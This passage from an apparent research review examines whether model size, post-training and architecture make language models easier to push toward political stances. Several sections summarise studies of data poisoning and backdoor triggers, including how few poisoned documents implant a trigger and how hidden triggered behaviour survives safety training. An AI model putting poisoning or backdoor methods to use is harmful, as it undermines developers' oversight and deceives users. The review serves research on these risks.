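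where N is the number of parameters, α_s is a constant for each family and γ_p is a constant for each percentage of altered examples. The constants absorb differences between families, so β describes how the shift changes with size within a family, on average. A separate analysis estimated the slope for Gemma 2 alone.

| Passes through the data | β, all families | Standard error | p-value | Slope for Gemma 2 |
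|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.402 | −0.138 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.249 | −0.238 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.081 | −0.172 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.030 | −0.148 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.141 |

The estimates for all families are positive throughout but small, and they are statistically significant only after four and five passes. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many parameters would shift by about 0.09 more after five passes (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.17), on a scale with a range of 2.

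Even this small effect may partly reflect larger models arguing the same stance better, because the score multiplies how hostile an answer is by how specific and persuasive it is. A maximally hostile answer scores 0.6 if it rates 3 out of 5 for both specificity and persuasiveness, and 0.8 if it rates 4 for both. That difference is about twice the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in model size.

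The fine-tuning method could also contribute. Every model was trained with LoRA at the same setting, which gives a larger model more added parameters to adjust. Graham and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 12B suggest that having more of these parameters can by itself increase a shift. Bowen and colleagues think full fine-tuning would be unlikely to give substantially different results, but they didn't test it.

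Size had a clearer effect on a second dataset, in which the altered examples were helpful answers to harmful requests. The coefficient after five passes was 0.063, on a scale half as wide. To explain their results, Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example or may lose their safety training more easily. The second explanation would apply more to harmful requests than to opinions about a politician, so the stronger result may not carry over to stances. On the third dataset, which taught models a hidden behaviour in computer code, the trend was positive but not significant after any pass.

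### The Gemma 2 exception

Larger Gemma 2 models shifted less. Based on the slope after five passes, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the shift by about 0.32. The average effect is in the opposite direction and less than a third as large.

Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight families will usually look more extreme than it is. They corrected for this by pulling Gemma 2's estimate towards those of the other families. After the correction, the probability that its trend on the Biden data is negative was still above 99% at every stage of training.

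Without Gemma 2, the effect of size on the Biden data is significant after every pass. But excluding Gemma 2 is hard to justify if the result is meant to describe models in general, because other developers may use the training methods that made it an exception. With only eight families, one more like Gemma 2 could change the average considerably.

The trend might mean that the larger Gemma 2 models are unusually resistant or that the smallest is unusually susceptible. Bowen and colleagues note that Gemma 2 2B shifted more than other models of about its size, which favours the second explanation. The 2B model also stood out under Bianchi's prompts, although prompting and fine-tuning may work differently. Bowen and colleagues mention distillation as a possible cause but did not test it.

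### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

All the datasets in that study had 5,000 examples, so 100 altered examples always made up 2%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, however, so the same 100 examples would be a smaller share. The extra text would make larger models harder to change in practice if the effect depends on the share of altered examples, but not if it depends on their number.

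Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Altered documents in the training data taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, known as a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

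The trigger worked at all four model sizes with 250 altered documents, but not with 100. Altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 altered documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
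| Documents needed to make up 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 altered documents, whereas it would have needed about 5,400 to match the smallest if success depended on the percentage of altered documents. An experiment that kept the percentage at 0.0035% would give the largest model almost 22 times as many altered documents as the smallest, and researchers might then mistake the effect of the extra documents for an effect of size.

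Souly and colleagues argue that their result fits with larger models being more susceptible, since the same 250 documents worked on larger models trained on more than 20 times as much unaltered text. This follows only if unaltered text weakens the effect at least a little. Halving or doubling the amount of text for their two smallest models made little difference. The simplest reading is that neither model size nor the amount of other text mattered much for this behaviour.

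Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of altered examples rather than their share of the data, and the same was true for GPT-3.5. These tests did not compare different sizes of one model.

Ordinary training data may dilute a stance more easily than a trigger. The trigger phrase doesn't occur in that data, so the model doesn't learn from it to respond to the phrase differently. But a politician or a tax policy may appear in thousands of ordinary documents that express other views. Even general assistant text weakened the effect that Graham and colleagues' economics answers had on other subjects. So we can't infer from Souly and colleagues' result how many partisan documents it would take to shift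 a large model's stance during pretraining.

The Biden data also don't show clearly how model size matters when the percentage of altered examples is very low. In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found that the effect of size was weaker at lower percentages after one pass through the data, but stronger at lower percentages after three to five passes. The lowest percentage they tested was 0.5%, thousands of times the percentage in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

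### The pull back towards pretraining

A model that shifts easily may also shift back easily. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the changes later training makes to a model's pretrained behaviour are easily undone. They call this elasticity and compare it to a stretched spring. Elasticity consists of resistance, a tendency to keep the pretrained behaviour, and rebound, a faster return to it when earlier fine-tuning has moved the model further away.

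Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose that D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is a smaller dataset used afterwards, and a little further training on something else follows. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

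where l is the amount of further training data relative to D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant limits". If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the further training damages the model's fit to D₂ roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and extends it to individual training examples.

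The derivation depends on simplifying assumptions, including one about how the probabilities in each dataset are distributed. The result includes dataset sizes but not the number of parameters, so the claim that larger models rebound more strongly relies on experiments.

In those experiments, Ji and colleagues first trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on smaller amounts of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how strongly the effect depends on size.

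A version of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens lost its trained-in behaviour faster at first than a version pretrained on 2 trillion. The two versions are the same size, so any difference between large and small models could come partly from how much text they were pretrained on.

Resistance to fine-tuning shows no clear increase with model size. Ji and colleagues saved copies of each model at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, although some of this may reflect how predictable each copy's answers were. The average gap in error between the two directions, over nine comparisons for each size, was 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for Llama 2 13B.

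### Two mechanisms, three predictions

Faster learning and a stronger return to pretraining behaviour make different predictions about what should happen as models grow.

| | If larger models learn faster | If larger models return more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shift from the same examples | Larger | Smaller, if the stance is rare in pretraining text |
| Later training on unrelated text | No clear prediction | Stance fades sooner |
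| Later training on the opposite stance | Stance reverses sooner | Stance reverses sooner |

The Biden data and most of the Tk-Instruct results support faster learning as an explanation for the initial shift. But Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on the opposite behaviour, where faster learning and a pull towards pretraining would produce the same result. Their larger models may have lost the positive tone quickly just because they learned the negative one quickly.

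The pull toward what a model learned in pretraining may sometimes favor a political stance. Pretraining text contains plenty of partisan writing, and a model's neutrality may come largely from later training. Fine-tuning on partisan answers could then return the model to something it had already learned, making the stance both easy to produce and slow to fade. This would not apply to a stance that hardly anyone expresses online.

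### Evidence on persistence

Studies of other trained-in changes suggest that these can last at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used large sets of generated documents to train false facts into models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B learned from articles, textbooks and similar texts that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models usually kept to the false fact when told to doubt their training and through a four-turn debate with another model. Models given the false fact only in a prompt often gave it up.

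Slocum and colleagues report that their method of implanting facts became more effective as models grew, and that the depth of those facts stayed constant or increased. They define depth as how far a model uses a fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a changed law of gravity, held up less well. This suggests that a change lasts better when it agrees with what the model learned in pretraining.

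These results concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not study values. Their method also used far more text than the stance experiments, since models typically adopted a false fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Most importantly, the challenges came from prompts, and a model that keeps its position in a debate could still lose it after further training.

Further training matters when a developer tries to remove a stance, or fine-tunes a model for another purpose without knowing that it has one. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that safety training was less effective at removing hidden, triggered behaviour from larger models. If larger models returned more strongly to their pretrained behaviour, safety training should have been more effective on them. But this finding may not apply to stances, because a hidden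 behaviour may survive if safety training never triggers it, while ordinary questions about a politician would bring out a stance.

The initial strength of a change is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, using several mixtures of altered and ordinary text. The trigger worked almost every time at first with every mixture. It became less reliable as training continued on ordinary text alone, and the speed of the decline depended on the mixture. They ran this test on only one model size.

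To test directly whether fine-tuned stances last longer in larger models, researchers could train several sizes of one model family until all had shifted by the same amount, even if the smaller models needed more examples. They would then train all the models on the same politically neutral text and repeat the unprompted questions at intervals. None of these studies did this. A larger shift immediately after fine-tuning doesn't show that the stance will last longer, because a large model might shift by four points and retain only one, while a small model shifts by two and retains both.

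## What do instruction tuning and safety training change?

Instruction tuning makes a model follow explicit requests for a stance more reliably, but narrows the range of answers it gives when no stance is requested. Safety training adds refusals and hedged answers, which can make a model look resistant to a stance it can express. Nearly all the models discussed so far had both kinds of training before testing, so differences between them may come from this training as well as from size.

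### Following a request

A base model given the prompt "argue for lower taxes" may write the argument, or it may write a list of similar essay titles. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on 22 tasks with many correct answers, which a program could check. Given only a description of the task, the base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time and the instruction-tuned models more than 70%.

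However, the instruction-tuned models often repeated answers. The table shows how many different valid answers the models gave in 100 attempts, averaged over the three families.

| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Base models needed examples to work out the task. With three examples, they gave about twice as many different valid answers as the instruction-tuned models.

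The closest evidence on stances comes from Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They asked models to write statements as a persona with a demographic label and an opinion, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported that opinion. Six of the models were made from Llama 2 base models, using three kinds of training. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example answers, wrote supporting statements 81.1% of the time. The rate was 87.8% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It was 90.3% with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and rewards the language model for answers that score well.

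The study included no base model, so it only compares the later stages. The RLHF models were Meta's own chat models, which had different training data from the other four. The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner because both sets of models belong to the Tulu 2 family. DPO raised success in that family by about 6 percentage points for political personas with an unusual combination of traits, such as a liberal who supports more military spending, and by about 4 points for typical ones.

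The RLHF models followed personas better, but their statements were up to 58.2% less diverse in meaning. The models' default answers also poorly predicted how well they followed a persona. They were better at voicing the side they had favoured in a multiple-choice survey only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance.

### A narrower range of answers

Part of the narrowing follows from how preference training works. RLHF rewards the answers people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to this trade-off:

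$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

Here π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model gives two political answers equally often, and a slight majority of raters prefers one, so its reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 10, the trained model gives the preferred answer 73% of the time. With β = 50, it gives that answer more than 99% of the time, although the raters' views haven't changed.

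Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from the distribution of human opinion. They gave each model a description of the setting and a survey question, took its probability for each permitted answer, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution P and the target distribution Q:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

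where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the answers. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If people split evenly between two answers and a model always gives the same one, the divergence is 0.31 with logarithms to base 2, or 0.22 with natural logarithms.

The table shows results for GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on surveys from many countries, and the Habermas dataset, in which people rated their opinions on a seven-option scale.

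| Model | Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 3 14B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Habermas | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Habermas | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Habermas | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

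Instruction tuning roughly tripled the divergence in Gemma and Qwen but raised it by only about half in Llama, so the size of the effect depends on the developer's method or data.

Spectrum tuning is an alternative to ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks, most without a single right answer, such as predicting survey responses. They trained base models on some of these and kept the rest for testing. Each training example contains a description followed by several answers from the same source, and the model's error is calculated only on the answers. Because the answers vary, the model does best by learning how common each one is. Across seven datasets and three models, the spectrum-tuned version was closer to the target than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally close in 10 and further away in one. Further training therefore doesn't have to narrow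 a model's answers.

The rescaling makes base models look more useful than they are. Base models put only about half their probability on the permitted answers, so in ordinary use they would often not answer the question. Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% on the permitted answers, and instruction-tuned models put slightly more.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well models adapt to examples, for instance by predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven, even though each instruction-tuned model could use the best of three prompt formats. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, the drop was small. Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, rose from 1.50 to 4.10 because the tuned model gave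 far too much probability to its wrong answers.

An overconfident model needs stronger evidence to change its answer. This might help explain why Bianchi's nine political examples hardly moved Llama 3.3 70B, although a plain political label had moved it far in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment. But Sorensen and colleagues tested only a much smaller Llama.

### Describing a distribution and producing it

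A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to describe a wider range of opinion. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer the World Values Survey as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions. They recorded the probability of each answer and separately asked the models to state what percentage of people there would choose it.

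The written percentages and the answer probabilities differed on the most likely answer for 37% of the questions. The written percentages were closer to the real distributions, with alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875 out of 1, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the answer probabilities. The difference came mainly from how evenly the answers were spread. On a measure of evenness, people averaged 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. The two methods identified the most common human answer about equally well.

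The written percentages may overstate what the models have learned about public opinion, because a guess spread evenly over the options scores well wherever people are divided. Without a persona, OLMo 3.1 32B's written percentages matched only one country's opinions better than Mongolia's, apparently because Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly. The study tested no base models, so it can't show that instruction tuning caused the gap. It does show that asking a model to estimate a group's views may produce a different stance from asking it to answer as a member of that group.

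### When training favours one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one side makes it harder to prompt towards the other. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each answer represents one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards each end of six dimensions, for 12 runs per model, and saved checkpoints during training. They used SFT for all three models, and also DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama.

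After SFT on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They could still follow an instruction to take the opposite side, but this ability declined as training continued. In RLHF and DPO, it also declined more when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover. One-sided training can therefore make a model more susceptible to the trained stance and less susceptible to its opposite.

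The researchers then tested whether the models could no longer identify the opposite answer or could identify it but wouldn't give it. They showed each model a description of one side and asked which of the two answers expressed it. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where prompting failed, and few of the failures were refusals. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default stance.

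The models may still have understood the opposite side when they failed the recognition test. The test used the same two-option format as the training, so a model with a strong tendency to choose the trained side would fail it even if it understood the other. Some copies that no longer chose the opposite answer could still argue for it in their own words, which suggests that this tendency explains the failures, at least early in training. With more training, the ability to argue for the opposite answer declined too.

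Developers could also try to build in the ability to follow a requested direction before post-training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from the problem that an ordinary model has to infer what kind of text it is writing from the text it has seen:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, k)$$

where w is the next token, c is the text so far and k is the kind of text. A few sentences in a new style can change P(k | c) and with it everything that follows. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives k through a separate input with 844 features that describe the coming passage. The text can't alter this input, and during pretraining the model learns to rely on it.

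Mancelle-3B followed the requested direction more strongly than Pythia 2.8B did after SFT. It did about as well as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text. A 400-million-parameter version also did better than an ordinary model of the same size trained with a matched recipe. The features cover text in general, so the result may not carry over fully to political stances.

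### Refusals and hedged answers

A model generalises from the examples in its safety training, so it may also decline harmless requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline. For example, it may refuse to speak as a conservative about abortion even if no rule forbids it.

The measured effect of instruction tuning and safety training on susceptibility depends on how researchers score refusals. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as a conservative persona and gives 40 conservative answers, 10 liberal ones and 50 refusals. If the researchers count refusals as failures to adopt the stance, the model adopted it 40% of the time. If they leave refusals out, the figure is 80%. If they force the model to choose, the 50 refusals become answers, and the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

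*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) found a large difference between two instruction-tuned models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both models answered 126 political prompts as themselves, as a liberal and as a conservative, with and without arguments for either side. Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on socially contentious subjects, while Gemma usually complied. Kabir then tried to push both models towards conservative answers by changing their activations directly. Gemma gave more conservative answers, but Llama mostly refused more often.

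Kabir argues that Llama refused because it lacked the internal concepts needed to reason as a conservative. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each political statement activated, on average, 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's political features, Gemma also began to refuse often.

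This shows that switching off a model's political features can make it refuse, but not that Llama's refusals have the same cause. The feature counts for the two models came from different autoencoders, and Llama's was trained on the base model. Switching off 71 unrelated features in Gemma would help show whether its refusals depend on losing political features or whether losing other features has the same effect.

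Llama 3.1 8B also seems able to take conservative positions, since it readily followed a right-authoritarian label when Bernardelle and colleagues gave it no option to refuse. Choosing "agree" is easier than arguing a case, so Llama may still be worse than Gemma at writing as a conservative. But we can't conclude from its refusals alone that it can't express the stance.

A system prompt can override a model's default neutrality just as easily. In Bućan and colleagues' audit of seven commercial models, 37.9% of answers were neutral without a persona, but only 1.9% were under one of the most extreme personas.

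### Training for even-handedness

Some developers train explicitly for political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, which rewards Claude models for answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

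Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, and it lets businesses that build on Claude set other values within its usage policy. It therefore aims to train Claude to be neutral by default, but not to resist every prompted stance.

Anthropic tests the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as an essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7.

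A model can score high and still be susceptible to stance manipulation. A model that writes an equally forceful essay for whichever side the user names would score close to 100%, but a single sentence would be enough to change its stance. A model that refused both requests might also treat the two sides equally, so Anthropic reports refusals separately. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

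Hedged answers are harder to score. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers and checked a sample with GPT-5. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

These scores can't isolate the effect of training either. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic found that such prompts can change the results noticeably. OpenAI also found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models, using its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Neither company's results compare a model with a copy that didn't receive the neutrality training.

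Developers of political simulations sometimes want to remove this neutrality. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to speak for political parties, first with SFT and then with DPO. It argues that DPO is needed because SFT changes only the model's style, so the model returns to its neutral default under hostile questioning. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a few hundred example answers were enough to change a model's stance. However, those experiments mostly used ordinary questions, and a stance that appears in ordinary answers might still disappear under hostile questioning.

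### What a clean test needs

To isolate the effects of post-training, researchers would give several copies of one base model different kinds of instruction and safety training, then apply the same manipulation to each. They would also need to record refusals and hedged answers separately from stances. A base model may not treat a persona prompt as an instruction, so the prompt isn't quite the same manipulation for it as for an instruction-tuned copy. Fine-tuning every copy on the same partisan examples would avoid much of this problem.

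Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, prune a base model and its instruction-tuned version to fit a persona, then compare the two. They run text that fits the persona through the model, estimate which weights matter most for it, and set the rest to zero. On a test of wealth-seeking answers, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 13B scored higher than the base version under all four pruning methods: 59.5% against 54.5%, 59.0% against 58.5%, 70.5% against 66.0%, and 65.0% against 64.5%.

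Ye and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning leaves the parts of the model that encode personas largely intact. Their comparison covers only one pair of models, one trait and one random seed, so it can't support much of a generalisation. All the scores are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, each score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, more than any of the differences. The comparison also omits both models' scores before pruning, so the instruction-tuned model may have started higher.

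The OLMo 3 models allow a cleaner test because their developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered the 7-billion-parameter versions by changing their internal representations. For the chat model, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. For the reasoning model, which learns to work through problems before answering, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. The paper suggests that safety training blocks attempts to override the chat model's persona, but it describes all the effects as small.

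*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also steered OLMo 3 7B through its activations. The effect was smaller after DPO than after SFT for three character traits (17 vs. 32 points, 26 vs. 42, and 11 vs. 23) but larger for a fourth (18 vs. 3). So even with one base model, the effect of a training stage depends on the trait. Neither experiment used prompts or partisan fine-tuning, but researchers could apply both to the same published copies.

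## Does architecture matter, or mainly the model family?

Model family predicts some aspects of a model's response to personas very well, while architecture has no clear effect of its own in the studies below. Architecture could still matter, because models with different architectures nearly always also differ in training data and post-training, and none of these studies holds those constant.

### Dense, mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

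A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer (the component that processes each position separately) into many smaller units called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has a total size of 397 billion parameters and an active size of 17 billion, the number it uses for any one token.

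Hybrid designs change the other main component, attention, which becomes expensive in long texts because it looks back at every earlier token. A state-space layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed length and updates it with each token. In its simplest form,

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the summary, y_t is the layer's output, and A, B and C are learned. A hybrid model uses both attention and state-space layers. Falcon-H1, from the United Arab Emirates, and the H models in IBM's Granite 4.0 family work this way. A model can be a hybrid and a mixture of experts at once.

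Either design could plausibly affect susceptibility. A fixed-length summary might lose the details of a persona described thousands of tokens earlier, and partisan fine-tuning might mostly change the experts that the router picks for political text.

A developer would have to test such ideas by training two models on the same text, giving them the same post-training and varying only the architecture. Castillo and colleagues did something close to this with their 400-million-parameter model and its matched counterpart. Such a comparison is expensive at full scale, and developers tend to introduce a new architecture together with new data and post-training.

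### Nine positions on ten topics

The widest comparison of open-weight models is *How Far Will They Go?* by Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026). They wrote 90 opinion statements, nine on each of ten topics such as abortion, gun policy and taxation, and ordered each set from far left to far right. They asked 31 instruction-tuned models to write social media posts expressing each opinion. Every model wrote ten posts per statement, or 900 per model, under a plain prompt that asked for an engaging post.

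Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated how accurately each post expressed the opinion, from 0 to 9. Refusals and off-topic posts scored 0. On 210 posts that people also rated, its agreement with their consensus was 0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The overall score is

$$\text{OW} = \frac{1}{TPN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{p=0}^{8}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{t,p,i}}{9}$$

where s is the rating of one post, T = 10 topics, P = 9 positions and N = 10 attempts. OW stands for Overton window, a term from politics for the range of opinions that people consider acceptable. The score is really an average, however. A model that expressed every position half as well as possible would get 0.5, and so would one that expressed half of them perfectly and refused the rest.

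Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the window tends to narrow as models grow, at least up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows their scores for the five families with several sizes.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest below 27B | Model of 27B to 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 | 0.96 (0.5B) | 0.90 (7B) | 0.96 (34B) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.97 (1B) | 0.92 (13B) | 0.96 (32B) |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.89 (0.35B) | 0.93 (7B) | 0.85 (32B) |
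| Gemma 3 | 0.87 (0.27B) | 0.85 (12B) | 0.94 (27B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.90 (0.8B) | 0.82 (9B) | 0.62 (27B) |

Below 27 billion parameters, the score falls as models get larger in four of the five families, though in Gemma the fall is no larger than the variation between attempts. At the next size up, Falcon-H1 and OLMo 2 return almost to their starting scores, and Gemma reaches its highest score. Only Qwen3.5 narrows substantially, and its scores rise again in the larger models, with 0.68 at 35 billion parameters and 0.75 at both 122 and 397 billion.

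Rank correlations between model size and score, calculated from all the published scores, are −0.2 for Falcon-H1, −0.3 for Granite, −0.4 for OLMo 2, −0.7 for Qwen3.5 and +0.5 for Gemma. With only four to eight models per family, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that windows narrow with size therefore comes mostly from Qwen3.5.

The strangest result also comes from Gemma 3, whose 1B model scored 0.25, the lowest of all 31 models. Small size can't be the reason, because the 270M version scored 0.87. The 1B model may have refused or gone off topic, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

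### What a low score means

Four of the nine positions on each topic are deliberately extreme, and some of the statements call for violence. A model that wrote perfect posts for the five mainstream positions and refused the four extreme ones would score 0.56. Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.62, so it might argue every mainstream position when asked. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a request for an ordinary partisan stance.

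The refusals or failures lowered most models' scores more on the right than on the left, though. Ruiz and colleagues also calculated each model's lean, the average position of its posts weighted by their ratings, from 0 (far left) to 8 (far right). Of the 31 models, 30 fall below the neutral value of 4. Most are only slightly below it, but even a model that refused the two positions furthest to the right and wrote everything else perfectly would have a lean of 3.0. Qwen3.5 27B has the lowest lean, 3.27. Across models, the gap between left and right was especially wide on immigration and LGBTQ rights.

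The task is also easier than adopting a persona, because the prompt states the opinion outright and the model only has to paraphrase it. With a persona, the model has to infer what a conservative, for example, would think about a subject the prompt doesn't mention. This difference helps explain why models with under a billion parameters do so well here, while Llama 3.3 70B, which followed a political label very closely in the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, ranks only 19th.

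### What the scores suggest about architecture

Falcon-H1 is a hybrid and OLMo 2 uses only attention, yet their average scores are almost identical (0.945 and 0.946). Granite's hybrids average 0.89, so the two hybrid families differ more from each other than Falcon-H1 does from OLMo 2. But the prompts were short, and a hybrid's fixed-length summary of earlier text would be most likely to cause trouble in long prompts.

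The closest comparison between dense and mixture-of-experts models is within Qwen3.5, where the dense 27B model scored 0.62 and the mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total parameters scored 0.68. The mixture-of-experts model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but its score was much closer to that of the dense 27B model than to that of the dense 4B model (0.92). In this family, total size therefore predicted the score better than active size did. Qwen3-Next, an older mixture-of-experts model from the same developer, Alibaba, also uses 3 billion parameters per token, out of 80 billion, but it scored 0.89, which is 0.21 higher than the Qwen3.5 model.

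Ruiz and colleagues suggest that how easily people can steer these models depends more on developers' post-training choices than on the type of architecture. The political asymmetry partly supports this. Nothing in the design of a state-space layer or a router would make it handle left-wing and right-wing opinions differently, so the asymmetry must come from training. But it could come from pretraining, and the study includes no base models, which would help separate the two stages.

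Family also explains only part of the variation in scores between models. Among the five families in the table, it accounts for 27% of that variation, or 46% without Gemma 3 1B. With this many families and models, chance alone would account for about 15%.

The study's comparison by country adds little. Models from the United Arab Emirates had the highest scores and Chinese models had some of the lowest, but all the Emirati models are Falcon-H1 and all the Chinese models are Qwen. Country, developer, data and post-training change together, and Ruiz and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive for a similar reason.

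### Steady answers and movable answers

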